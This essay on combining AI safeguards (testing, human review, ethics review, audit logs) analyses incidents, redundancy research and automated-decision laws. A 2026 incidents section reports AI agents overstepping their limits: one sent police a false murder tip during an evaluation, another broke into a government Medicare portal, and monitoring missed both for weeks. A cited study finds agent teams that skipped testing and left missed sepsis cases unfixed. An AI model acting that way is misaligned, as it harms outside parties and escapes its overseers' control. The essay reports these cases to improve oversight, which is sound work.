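In part of the affair, a model scored applications for risk. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported that they weren't told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little chance of noticing how nationality affected the scores.

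A test that compared the scores of Dutch and foreign applicants could have exposed the discrimination. It wouldn't have exposed the repayment rule, because the authority applied that rule after the model had scored the applicants. In 2017, one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice.

### AI agents in 2026

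On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). It filled in a form on a police site and wrote that it might have information about the case.

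Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A reviewer of the instructions might have noticed the gap beforehand, and a person approving each submission would have had a good chance of stopping the false tip.

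The police site marked the tip as spam and it never reached an investigator, which limited the harm after Anthropic's own safeguards had failed. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

A month earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

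OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the intrusion, which it found in mid-August while reviewing old records after another incident. It then took nearly four more weeks to e-mail a public inbox. The agency read the e-mail the next day but didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Faster log reading could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion.

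A deliberate search of the records can miss an incident. Anthropic used AI agents to search its transcripts for cases in which models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including one incident from January. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a full working year, so software has to do most of the reading. The outside evaluator's request helped because it made staff look at the records for a different reason.

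Human review can also stop what other safeguards don't, as a reviewer did in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident.

### Could one safeguard have caught them all?

Each cell below shows, in order, whether the safeguard was in place, whether it could have revealed the fault, and whether anyone acted in time. A dash means there was no safeguard to act on, and a question mark means the answer is unclear from public accounts. Legal advice counts as partial ethics review, and the log column includes monitoring, audits and outside inquiries.

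| Case | Testing | Human review | Ethics review | Audit log and its readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No, yes, – | No, yes, – | No, no, – | Yes, yes, no |
| Tempe | Partly, yes, no | Yes, yes, no | No, yes, – | Yes, perhaps, no |
| Robodebt | Partly, yes, no | No, yes, – | Partly, yes, no | Yes, yes, no |
| Dutch benefits | ?, partly, no | Yes, hardly, no | Partly, yes, no | Yes, yes, no |
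| False police tip | ?, yes, no | No, yes, – | ?, perhaps, no | Yes, only afterwards, no |
| Medicare portal | ?, perhaps, no | No, perhaps, – | ?, perhaps, no | Yes, only afterwards, no |

These codes are judgements, and another reader of the same findings might code some entries differently. For example, Knight's entry for human review refers to a second technician checking the installation, but someone who counted only checks of individual trades would answer no to the second question.

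No single safeguard could have caught all six faults before they did harm. Ethics reviewers couldn't have found the missed server at Knight. Officials who examined one Dutch application at a time were unlikely to see discrimination across thousands. Testers could have compared the Dutch scores by nationality, but that wouldn't have exposed the repayment rule.

The log comes closest to protecting against all of these failures, since it could have revealed something in every case. But the model had already sent the false tip by the time it appeared in the records. Software that monitored the agents continuously could have raised an alarm within seconds, but it would also have needed the power to block actions to prevent the first harmful one.

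Testing contributed to several of the failures. The Tempe crash happened during a road test, the police tip came from an automated evaluation, and Knight's earlier loss came from leftover test data. Tests that can affect the outside world therefore need their own safeguards.

A single exception would disprove the claim that one safeguard catches everything, so six cases are enough. They can't show how often each safeguard fails, because they were chosen because different safeguards failed in them. Counting the answers in the table would mostly reflect that selection.

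### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects news stories and other reports of harm or near-harm and groups them by event. Researchers have labelled some entries by sector, type of harm and level of human oversight.

The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news and sort them by features such as industry, type of harm and severity. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents by risk, cause and severity. It takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, so finding the same trend in both is not independent confirmation.

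The human oversight label gives a partial answer to the first of the three questions, but only for human review. None of these collections systematically records whether an organisation tested the system, reviewed its ethics or read its logs. No published study appears to have coded all four safeguards across a large set of incidents.

News stories rarely contain enough information for such a study. On the day of Knight's losses, a reporter couldn't have known that nobody had checked the eighth server. The SEC published its findings more than 14 months later, and the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. Someone who coded the first news stories would often have to write "unknown" or assume that a safeguard didn't exist because nobody had mentioned it.

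### Why counting incidents can mislead

When a safeguard works, there is usually no incident to record. Suppose one reviewer catches 99 of 100 faults and another catches only one. The first adds one case to an incident database and the second adds 99. Every case records a reviewer's failure, so a reader can't tell from a single case whether the reviewer was good or bad.

Databases also lack a count of the systems in use, so the same incidents could make human review look helpful or harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems in use failed, and 60 of those 100 had a human reviewer. If 800 of the 1,000 had a reviewer, 7.5% of the reviewed systems failed, compared with 20% of the others. If only 400 had one, the figures are 15% and about 7%.

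Organisations tend to put human reviewers on their riskiest systems, so even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show whether reviewers prevent harm. Canada, for example, requires a human decision only for systems at its two highest impact levels. Those systems might cause more serious incidents than the rest even if the reviewers were preventing most of the harm. A fair comparison would need systems with similar risks, some with reviewers and some without.

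Drawing the cases from official findings creates another bias. Investigators can reconstruct a failure in detail only if it left records, which helps explain why every case in the table has a log. Companies that search their records carefully also find more incidents to disclose, as Anthropic did when it searched more transcripts.

Hindsight makes faults look easier to find than they were. Anyone who knows about Knight's losses will see the 97 e-mails as an obvious warning. To judge whether a competent employee should have reacted that morning, one would need to know how many similar messages arrived on ordinary days and turned out to be harmless. The SEC's order doesn't give that number. Hindsight also affects the second answer in every cell of the table, because the coder already knows where to look.

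A better study would give coders only documents written before the outcome was known, mixed with documents from similar systems that didn't fail. If the coders flagged the missing check at Knight but also flagged most of the systems that ran safely, the warning would have been much less useful than it now seems. Organisations could supply the missing cases where safeguards worked by recording each release that testers blocked and each output that a reviewer stopped. Aviation has long had a similar record in the confidential reports that American pilots and controllers send to NASA about mistakes that didn't end in an accident.

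## How safeguards affect one another

None of the four safeguards could have caught all six faults in time, and each can catch something that the others miss, so it makes sense to use all four. But adding a safeguard also changes how well the others work. An officer may check less carefully once she hears that the tool passed its tests, while an auditor may find a fault that testers then look for in every later version.

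### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered protection comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the model. Each barrier between a hazard and a victim is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and its holes are the barrier's weaknesses. The holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up. At the bank, one hole might be a set of test cases with no weekly-paid applicants, and another might be a tired loan officer.

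Another slice helps a great deal only if its holes are unrelated to those in the other slices, though the picture suggests that it always does. AHRQ PSNet's *swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, warns that the holes may be related. Hospitals have several checks to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, but in an emergency staff may skip all of them at once. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* reports that Reason also counted poor management decisions among the weaknesses. A single such decision can make holes in several slices.

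Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much it matters whether safeguards fail independently. If a system has ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, nine of the layers add no protection.

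Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared failures. Suppose each of the bank's four safeguards misses a serious fault 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 times. Now suppose a single cause, such as a rushed launch, defeats all four 1% of the time, and their other misses are independent. All four then miss the fault about once in 100 times. Adding a fifth safeguard with the same vulnerability would hardly change that figure, but making that cause half as common would nearly halve it.

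Dung and Mai also compare seven methods of making AI systems behave as their developers intend with seven conditions that could defeat those methods. Three methods that take few extra resources to add to current systems, including training on human feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses. The comparison can't show how far the bank's four safeguards share weaknesses, because it is theoretical, mostly concerns training techniques, and leaves out evaluations, monitoring and governance. Dung and Mai advise researchers that a method that fails more often, but for different reasons, can be the better addition. This advice also applies to the bank's safeguards, and the covariance formula leads to the same conclusion.

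### One cause, several failures

When many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear sites to protect against terrorists, Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra protection can backfire in three ways. An added component can disable the others, people can do less because they rely on each other, and an organisation can take bigger risks because its members feel safe.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also explode and destroy the other engines. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the engines. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing (far higher than for a real engine) and the plane can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and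 1.6% with four. Two engines are safest, and three are worse than one. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

Safeguards for AI can also cause failures. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police during an evaluation. A detailed audit log can harm applicants if it contains their payslips and a thief copies them.

More often, something outside the safeguards weakens several of them. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a common external cause. A bank can stop a failure from spreading by keeping its safeguards apart, for example by running tests on a copy of the system. Separating them doesn't help if the bank gives everyone the same wrong information.

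The table shows how four ordinary causes could weaken every safeguard on the loan tool. The examples are invented.

| Common cause | Testing | Human review | Ethics review | Audit of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's requirement says that a month has four weeks | Testers work out the "correct" scores with the same rule | Officers learn the rule in training | The committee reads only "monthly income" | The auditor recalculates with the same rule and finds no error |
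| The supplier wrongly says that the tool reads every document | Testers include no scanned letters | Officers assume that the score reflects the letter | The committee doesn't ask what the tool ignores | The auditor doesn't ask for the original files |
| The launch date can't move | Testers drop the unusual cases | Officers start without practice | The committee meets after the design is final | Engineers leave the pay period out of the log |
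| The bank cuts the budget | Testers run fewer cases | Each officer gets more files | The committee loses its outside expert | Nobody has time to read the log |

The mistaken requirement is the hardest to notice because everyone can work carefully and still agree on the wrong answer. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the requirement with an independent source, such as an applicant's yearly pay divided by 12. A tight budget is easier to notice because the officers will complain, but managers may treat the smaller test and the unread log as separate problems when both result from the tight budget.

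### Similar AI models in every role

A supplier could use one AI model to write the loan tool, another to generate its test cases and a third to review the code. The bank could then use a fourth to summarise the log. If these models were trained on much the same text, they may all make the mistake of treating a month as four weeks. The program, the expected test results and the summary would then match.

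This problem can exist even when the developers and checkers work for separate companies. Ghanem explains that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for independent checking, defines the checkers' independence from the developers in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same underlying model. Even models from different vendors may have learned from the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same errors.

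Models are still worth using as checkers. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems with no human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found.

A bank can also get independent checks without hiring more people. Conventional programs that analyse code by fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, don't tend to make the same mistakes as a language model. But they catch only certain kinds of fault, and a valid proof that the tool correctly multiplies by 4 wouldn't reveal that 4 is the wrong number of weeks in a month. Ghanem therefore wants people to keep authority over the specification. Those people also need a source other than the model, since asking the same model how many weeks are in a month adds no independence.

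### When people rely on each other

Human safeguards differ from spare engines because people know about each other and may check less carefully as a result. For example, an officer who believes that the auditor will find any mistake has less reason to look for one, and the auditor may assume that the officer has already looked.

How much harm this does depends on how strongly people react. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replied to Sagan by varying his assumptions. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard makes every guard less effective. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from three of the assumptions Bunn compares.

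| Effect of each added guard on every guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% |
| Falls by 15% of its current level | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Falls by 5% of its current level | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Four guards are barely better than one in the top row but far better in the bottom row. Bunn notes that nobody has published data on which row is closest to reality. Adding guards can even make each one more effective, because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He recommends measuring the effect in mock attacks. A bank could run a similar test by giving two groups of officers files with the same planted errors and telling only one group that the tool has passed its tests.

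Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5% of these cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 doses, or 1%, were checked independently.

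The required double-checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with one, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they see a reason for it. But the study didn't assign checks at random, so the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful anyway.

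The 36 independent checks in these results are too few to show whether independent checking works. The results also don't show that the nurses made less effort. A second nurse can concentrate fully and still accept a wrong dose because her colleague has just read it aloud. The study shows that even when nearly all nurses perform a second check, the check may not be independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a record of a completed check doesn't prove it was independent, so the nurses' signatures wouldn't reveal this problem.

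Other studies don't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks are better than one. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent double-checks from those that weren't independent. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks, although its authors doubted that the difference was large enough to matter to patients. ISMP, an American medication safety organisation, replied to the 2020 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It still recommends independent double-checks, but only where hospitals choose them with care.

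### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave a problem for each other to handle. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of agents to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

The instructions called for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

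With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two least capable ones. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

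In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. Teams that discovered this were also less likely to try to fix it. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the work. Across all the models, the single agents' estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

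Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager, and then told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the sepsis task, none of this closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with power to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

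All the models came from Anthropic. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome. The score depends partly on how the agents weighed lives against cost, so a low score doesn't always mean careless work. People may not respond as these agents did. Still, naming one person who must check the whole loan tool costs a bank very little, and dividing the responsibility among four departments could leave nobody checking how the parts work together.

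### Taking more risks because protection exists

Sagan's third warning is that people may offset a gain in safety by behaving less safely. For example, he cites research that laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

He explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 in a similar way. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could affect the seals. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

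This is the least certain of the three warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same decision and put more weight on NASA's rules and culture, which had led people to accept risks unless someone could prove they were extreme. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing security force and supported only two of Sagan's three mechanisms, because risk-taking on its own did not make the system backfire.

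A safeguard's benefit disappears if it leads people to accept enough extra risk. An officer who catches 36.7% of errors lets about 13 through if the tool makes 20 in 1,000 loans. If the bank accepts a tool that makes 40 because she will review its results, about 25 get through, which is more than the 20 it would have with the better tool and no officer. Her review stops making up for the worse tool at about 32 errors per 1,000 loans. The bank can avoid this by setting the standard for the tool before it decides who will review the results.

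### How one safeguard can improve another

So far the safeguards have mostly weakened each other, but they can also supply each other with information. An ethics committee can tell testers which groups to compare. Testers can measure how many errors the officers catch as well as how many the tool makes. Logged cases in which officers overruled the tool can show where it tends to go wrong, and auditors can turn them into new tests.

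In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) build some of these links into a method for checking AI agents in drug development. They treat human review as part of the system under test, not as a reason to rate the agent as less risky. They also specify in advance which monitoring results should lead to new tests. In one of their examples, an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial may read the trial's requirements correctly and find the right records, but still produce a misleading ranking because one step fails to pass on how many patients each hospital can currently take. Tests of the separate steps would miss this. The method draws on published guidance and interviews with 18 experts, and Burugupalli and colleagues haven't yet shown that it prevents failures.

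### The weekly-pay error, from override to new test

Suppose the bank releases the loan tool with the weekly-pay error and handles 1,000 applications a month, 100 of them from weekly-paid people. In the third month, officers overrule the tool on 18 of the other 900 applications, or 2%. They also overrule it on nine of the 100 applications from weekly-paid people, when the same rate would give two. Chance alone would produce nine or more about once in 5,000 months, so the auditor asks for the nine files.

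The officers write in their notes that the tool's income figure was too low. The auditor recalculates the pay from the payslips and finds that the tool multiplies weekly pay by 4 to get monthly income. The developers correct this, and the testers add weekly-paid applicants to their cases. They also add people paid every two weeks, since the tool may multiply their pay by 2 instead of by 26 ÷ 12, or about 2.17. The officers hadn't reported that error, but the testers know to check for it because the auditor explained the first one.

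The ethics committee then asks who was harmed by the wrong refusals. If weekly-paid applicants at this bank tend to be poorer, the committee can require the testers to report wrong refusals by pay period for every new version. It can also tell the bank to reopen old refusals, using the names in the log to identify the applicants.

Next, the testers measure how often the officers catch the old error. They plant 50 files containing it, and the officers catch 15, or 30%. If the officers caught the same share before, the nine overrides that month imply about 30 wrong scores, of which about 21 went unnoticed. Without this test, a manager might have concluded from the nine overrides that human review had dealt with the problem.

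After the correction, overrides for weekly-paid applicants should fall to about two a month. They would also fall if the officers stopped checking, so the testers need to keep planting a few errors to tell the two explanations apart.

This process fails easily. An officer who notices the low income might correct it on the form and run the tool again, so the log would show an ordinary approval instead of an override. Even when overrides are logged, officers may keep correcting the same error for years if no one is assigned to read the overrides.

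The links can also spread mistakes. If the testers treat every override as the right answer, their new cases will include the officers' errors and prejudices. For example, if the officers tend to overrule refusals for people who work at a well-known local firm, the next version of the tool would have to favour those people to pass its tests. The auditor should therefore check each override against the payslips and later repayments before the testers use it.

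## When one safeguard may replace another

Sometimes an organisation can't use one of the four safeguards. For example, a bank that has never lent to self-employed people has no past loans to them on which to test its scoring tool. It could have loan officers decide those applications without the tool until it has enough results to test it. Whether this can acceptably replace testing depends on what testing would have caught.

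### Compensating controls in payment-card security

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard published by the PCI Security Standards Council. If a business can't meet one of the requirements, it may use a "compensating control", a different measure that offsets the same risk. According to WithPCI's copy of the standard's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, the measure must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a "similar level of defense".

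Suppose a shop's staff can manage its old servers only through one shared administrator account, so the records show each action but not which employee took it. The shop could make each employee log in under their own name and run administrator commands through a program that records who ran them. This serves the purpose of the original requirement, which is to let investigators trace each action to a person.

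The standard makes this option hard to abuse. The business must have a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting the requirement, and it can't count a measure that it already has to take for the same item. A business that just prefers another method has to use a separate procedure, intended for organisations that can design, test and maintain their own controls. PCI SSC adds that an assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it.

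The Council doesn't approve compensating controls. *Will the PCI Security Standards Council "approve" my organization's implementation*, an answer on its website, explains that the Council is not on site and can't review a business's whole security environment. An assessor who can see the other controls has to decide whether one is adequate. The same measure might therefore be an adequate replacement at one business but not at another.

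### Three tests for a replacement

For AI safeguards, "intent" and "level of defense" come down to three tests that a replacement has to pass:

- **Same faults.** It has a real chance of catching every kind of fault that the original catches.
- **No later.** It acts at least as early as the original, with at least as much power to prevent the harm.
- **No more misses.** Someone has measured its miss probability for those faults, and it is no higher than the original's.

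A safeguard that is already in place can't replace another simply by staying in place. In the earlier example, the weekly-pay error got past both the testers and the loan officer 20% of the time. That rate already includes the officer's review, so removing testing would raise it to 50%, her own miss rate.

The bank could try to make up for the lost testing with more officers. A second officer who never sees the first one's decision would bring the figure down to 25%, which is still worse than before. A third would bring it down to 12.5%. At five minutes per file each, three officers need 250 hours for every 1,000 applications, while the testers have to find the error only once. More officers also won't catch faults that show up only across many files, such as the tool refusing reliable borrowers more often in the south than in the north, because they read files one at a time.

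Measuring the miss probability precisely takes many planted faults. If the replacement misses 10 of 50, its true miss probability could be from about 10% to 33%. If it misses 100 of 500, the range narrows to about 17% to 24%. Since no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, the bank has to decide beforehand how much higher the replacement's miss probability may be. Medical researchers call this limit a non-inferiority margin.

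The plan for self-employed applicants does well on these tests only because the bank doesn't use the tool on those applicants, so the tool can't harm them. If the officers saw the tool's score while deciding, the plan would fail, because the bank would be relying on them to catch errors it had never measured.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Several laws make it easier to replace one safeguard with another. They remove some duties once a person takes part in a decision, even if nobody has measured which errors that person catches.

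The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention".

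Exceptions apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Even then, people keep certain protections, such as being able to ask for a human to intervene and for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

If a loan officer makes the decision, the bank can argue that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. The rest of the regulation still applies, including its requirement that personal data be accurate. But an applicant who is paid weekly may lose her right to an explanation of the tool's logic, which could have shown her that the tool multiplies weekly pay by 4. The officer might not notice the error either.

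The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) restricted this way of avoiding the rules in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German company SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

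On that view, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges saw this gap as a way to get around Article 22. They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. If the exception is a national law, that law must require appropriate statistical methods, steps to reduce errors, and human intervention for people who ask for it. Lawful automated scoring therefore needs both something close to testing and access to a human reviewer.

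The ruling concerned a separate company that sold scores to lenders, so it doesn't settle what happens when a bank runs its own tool. The same reasoning could apply if the bank's officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. That share alone wouldn't prove that the officers are careless, since careful officers would also agree with an accurate tool nearly every time. To tell whether they are careful, the bank has to know what the officers do when the score is wrong.

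The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped them.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

In New York City, human involvement can remove the duty to have an audit. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race or gender category by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any category. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 60% of men, the ratio for women is 0.5. Employers must publish the results.

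The law covers only tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

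Suppose a fault makes a tool score women ten points too low. An employer who gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it no longer needs one, even though the fault still lowers women's overall marks by three points, compared with four before.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls their discretion "unfettered". It reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

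For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these audits. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters have enough discretion. Outsiders can't tell which, so the study doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law.

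The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Even if some of those turn out to be lawful, the department probably missed most of the violations.

A published audit has gaps too. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole process in which recruiters use it. An audit of the tool alone can't show whether recruiters correct its bias or add to it. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a workshop that the law leaves out disability, and that advocates heard this was because disability discrimination would be too hard to measure (National Academies'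 *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025)). An employer with excellent impact ratios could still be discriminating against disabled applicants.

### California, Colorado and Canada

New rules on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business can avoid this label by showing human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

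These conditions are sensible, and a reviewer who clicks "agree" 300 times a day wouldn't meet them. But they describe how the reviewer works and don't require anyone to measure how many errors she catches. The radiologists who misread mammograms after wrong suggestions knew how to interpret the output, had the images in front of them and were free to disagree.

California also allows the opposite exchange, in which good test results can replace a human appeal. A business covered by the rules must normally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. An employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. In practice, an employer would need test results to show this. An applicant with unusual circumstances might still need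 the appeal because the tests didn't include anyone like her.

Colorado's law, by contrast, applies to technology that people use to "materially influence" an important decision about someone (Colorado General Assembly). Before the state wrote its detailed rules, CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked it to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human "retains full decision authority". CCIA argued that a low threshold for applying the law would disrupt routine business.

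The rules that Colorado's Attorney General adopted in November 2026 instead presume that an AI score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules' example of a hiring manager who examines work samples and interviews every candidate, but to whom the presumption applies because the manager also looks at each candidate's AI score.

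The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. It can also point to decisions that went against the tool. An employer whose manager hires the first name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

If the presumption stands, the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. The candidate can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without help from AI. An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids these duties, so Colorado still lets one human review replace another safeguard, but the employer has to prove that the review took place.

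CCIA's concern about cost is fair when a recruiter uses a chatbot to tidy her interview notes, but Colorado already excludes trivial and clerical uses. The concern is less convincing for scores, because experiments show that scores can change people's judgement even when they believe they are deciding for themselves.

A manager's occasional disagreement with the tool is weaker evidence of independent review than it may seem, because a careless manager could overrule a few scores at random. The share of deliberately planted errors that the manager catches would be much better evidence.

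Staney notes that these rules are not yet final and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The presumption also settles only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

Canada's federal Directive has no such exemption. It applies when a system gives an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary during the decision process, regardless of evidence about how carefully the officer works. However, the Government of Canada excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. If a federal department used the loan tool, the Directive would cover it because it scores people. A separate program that only converted weekly pay to monthly pay might be excluded, even though the loan tool makes its error in that step.

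### Reading mammograms with AI in Sweden

The best case for replacing one safeguard with another comes from medicine, where researchers measured the result before hospitals made the change. In Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second radiologist's work.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each lower-risk examination, and two read each of the others. About 90% of examinations had only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

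An early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*). That was reassuring, but counting the cancers radiologists find doesn't show how many they miss, so the researchers also counted interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the miss rates are calculated from the trial's sensitivity figures.

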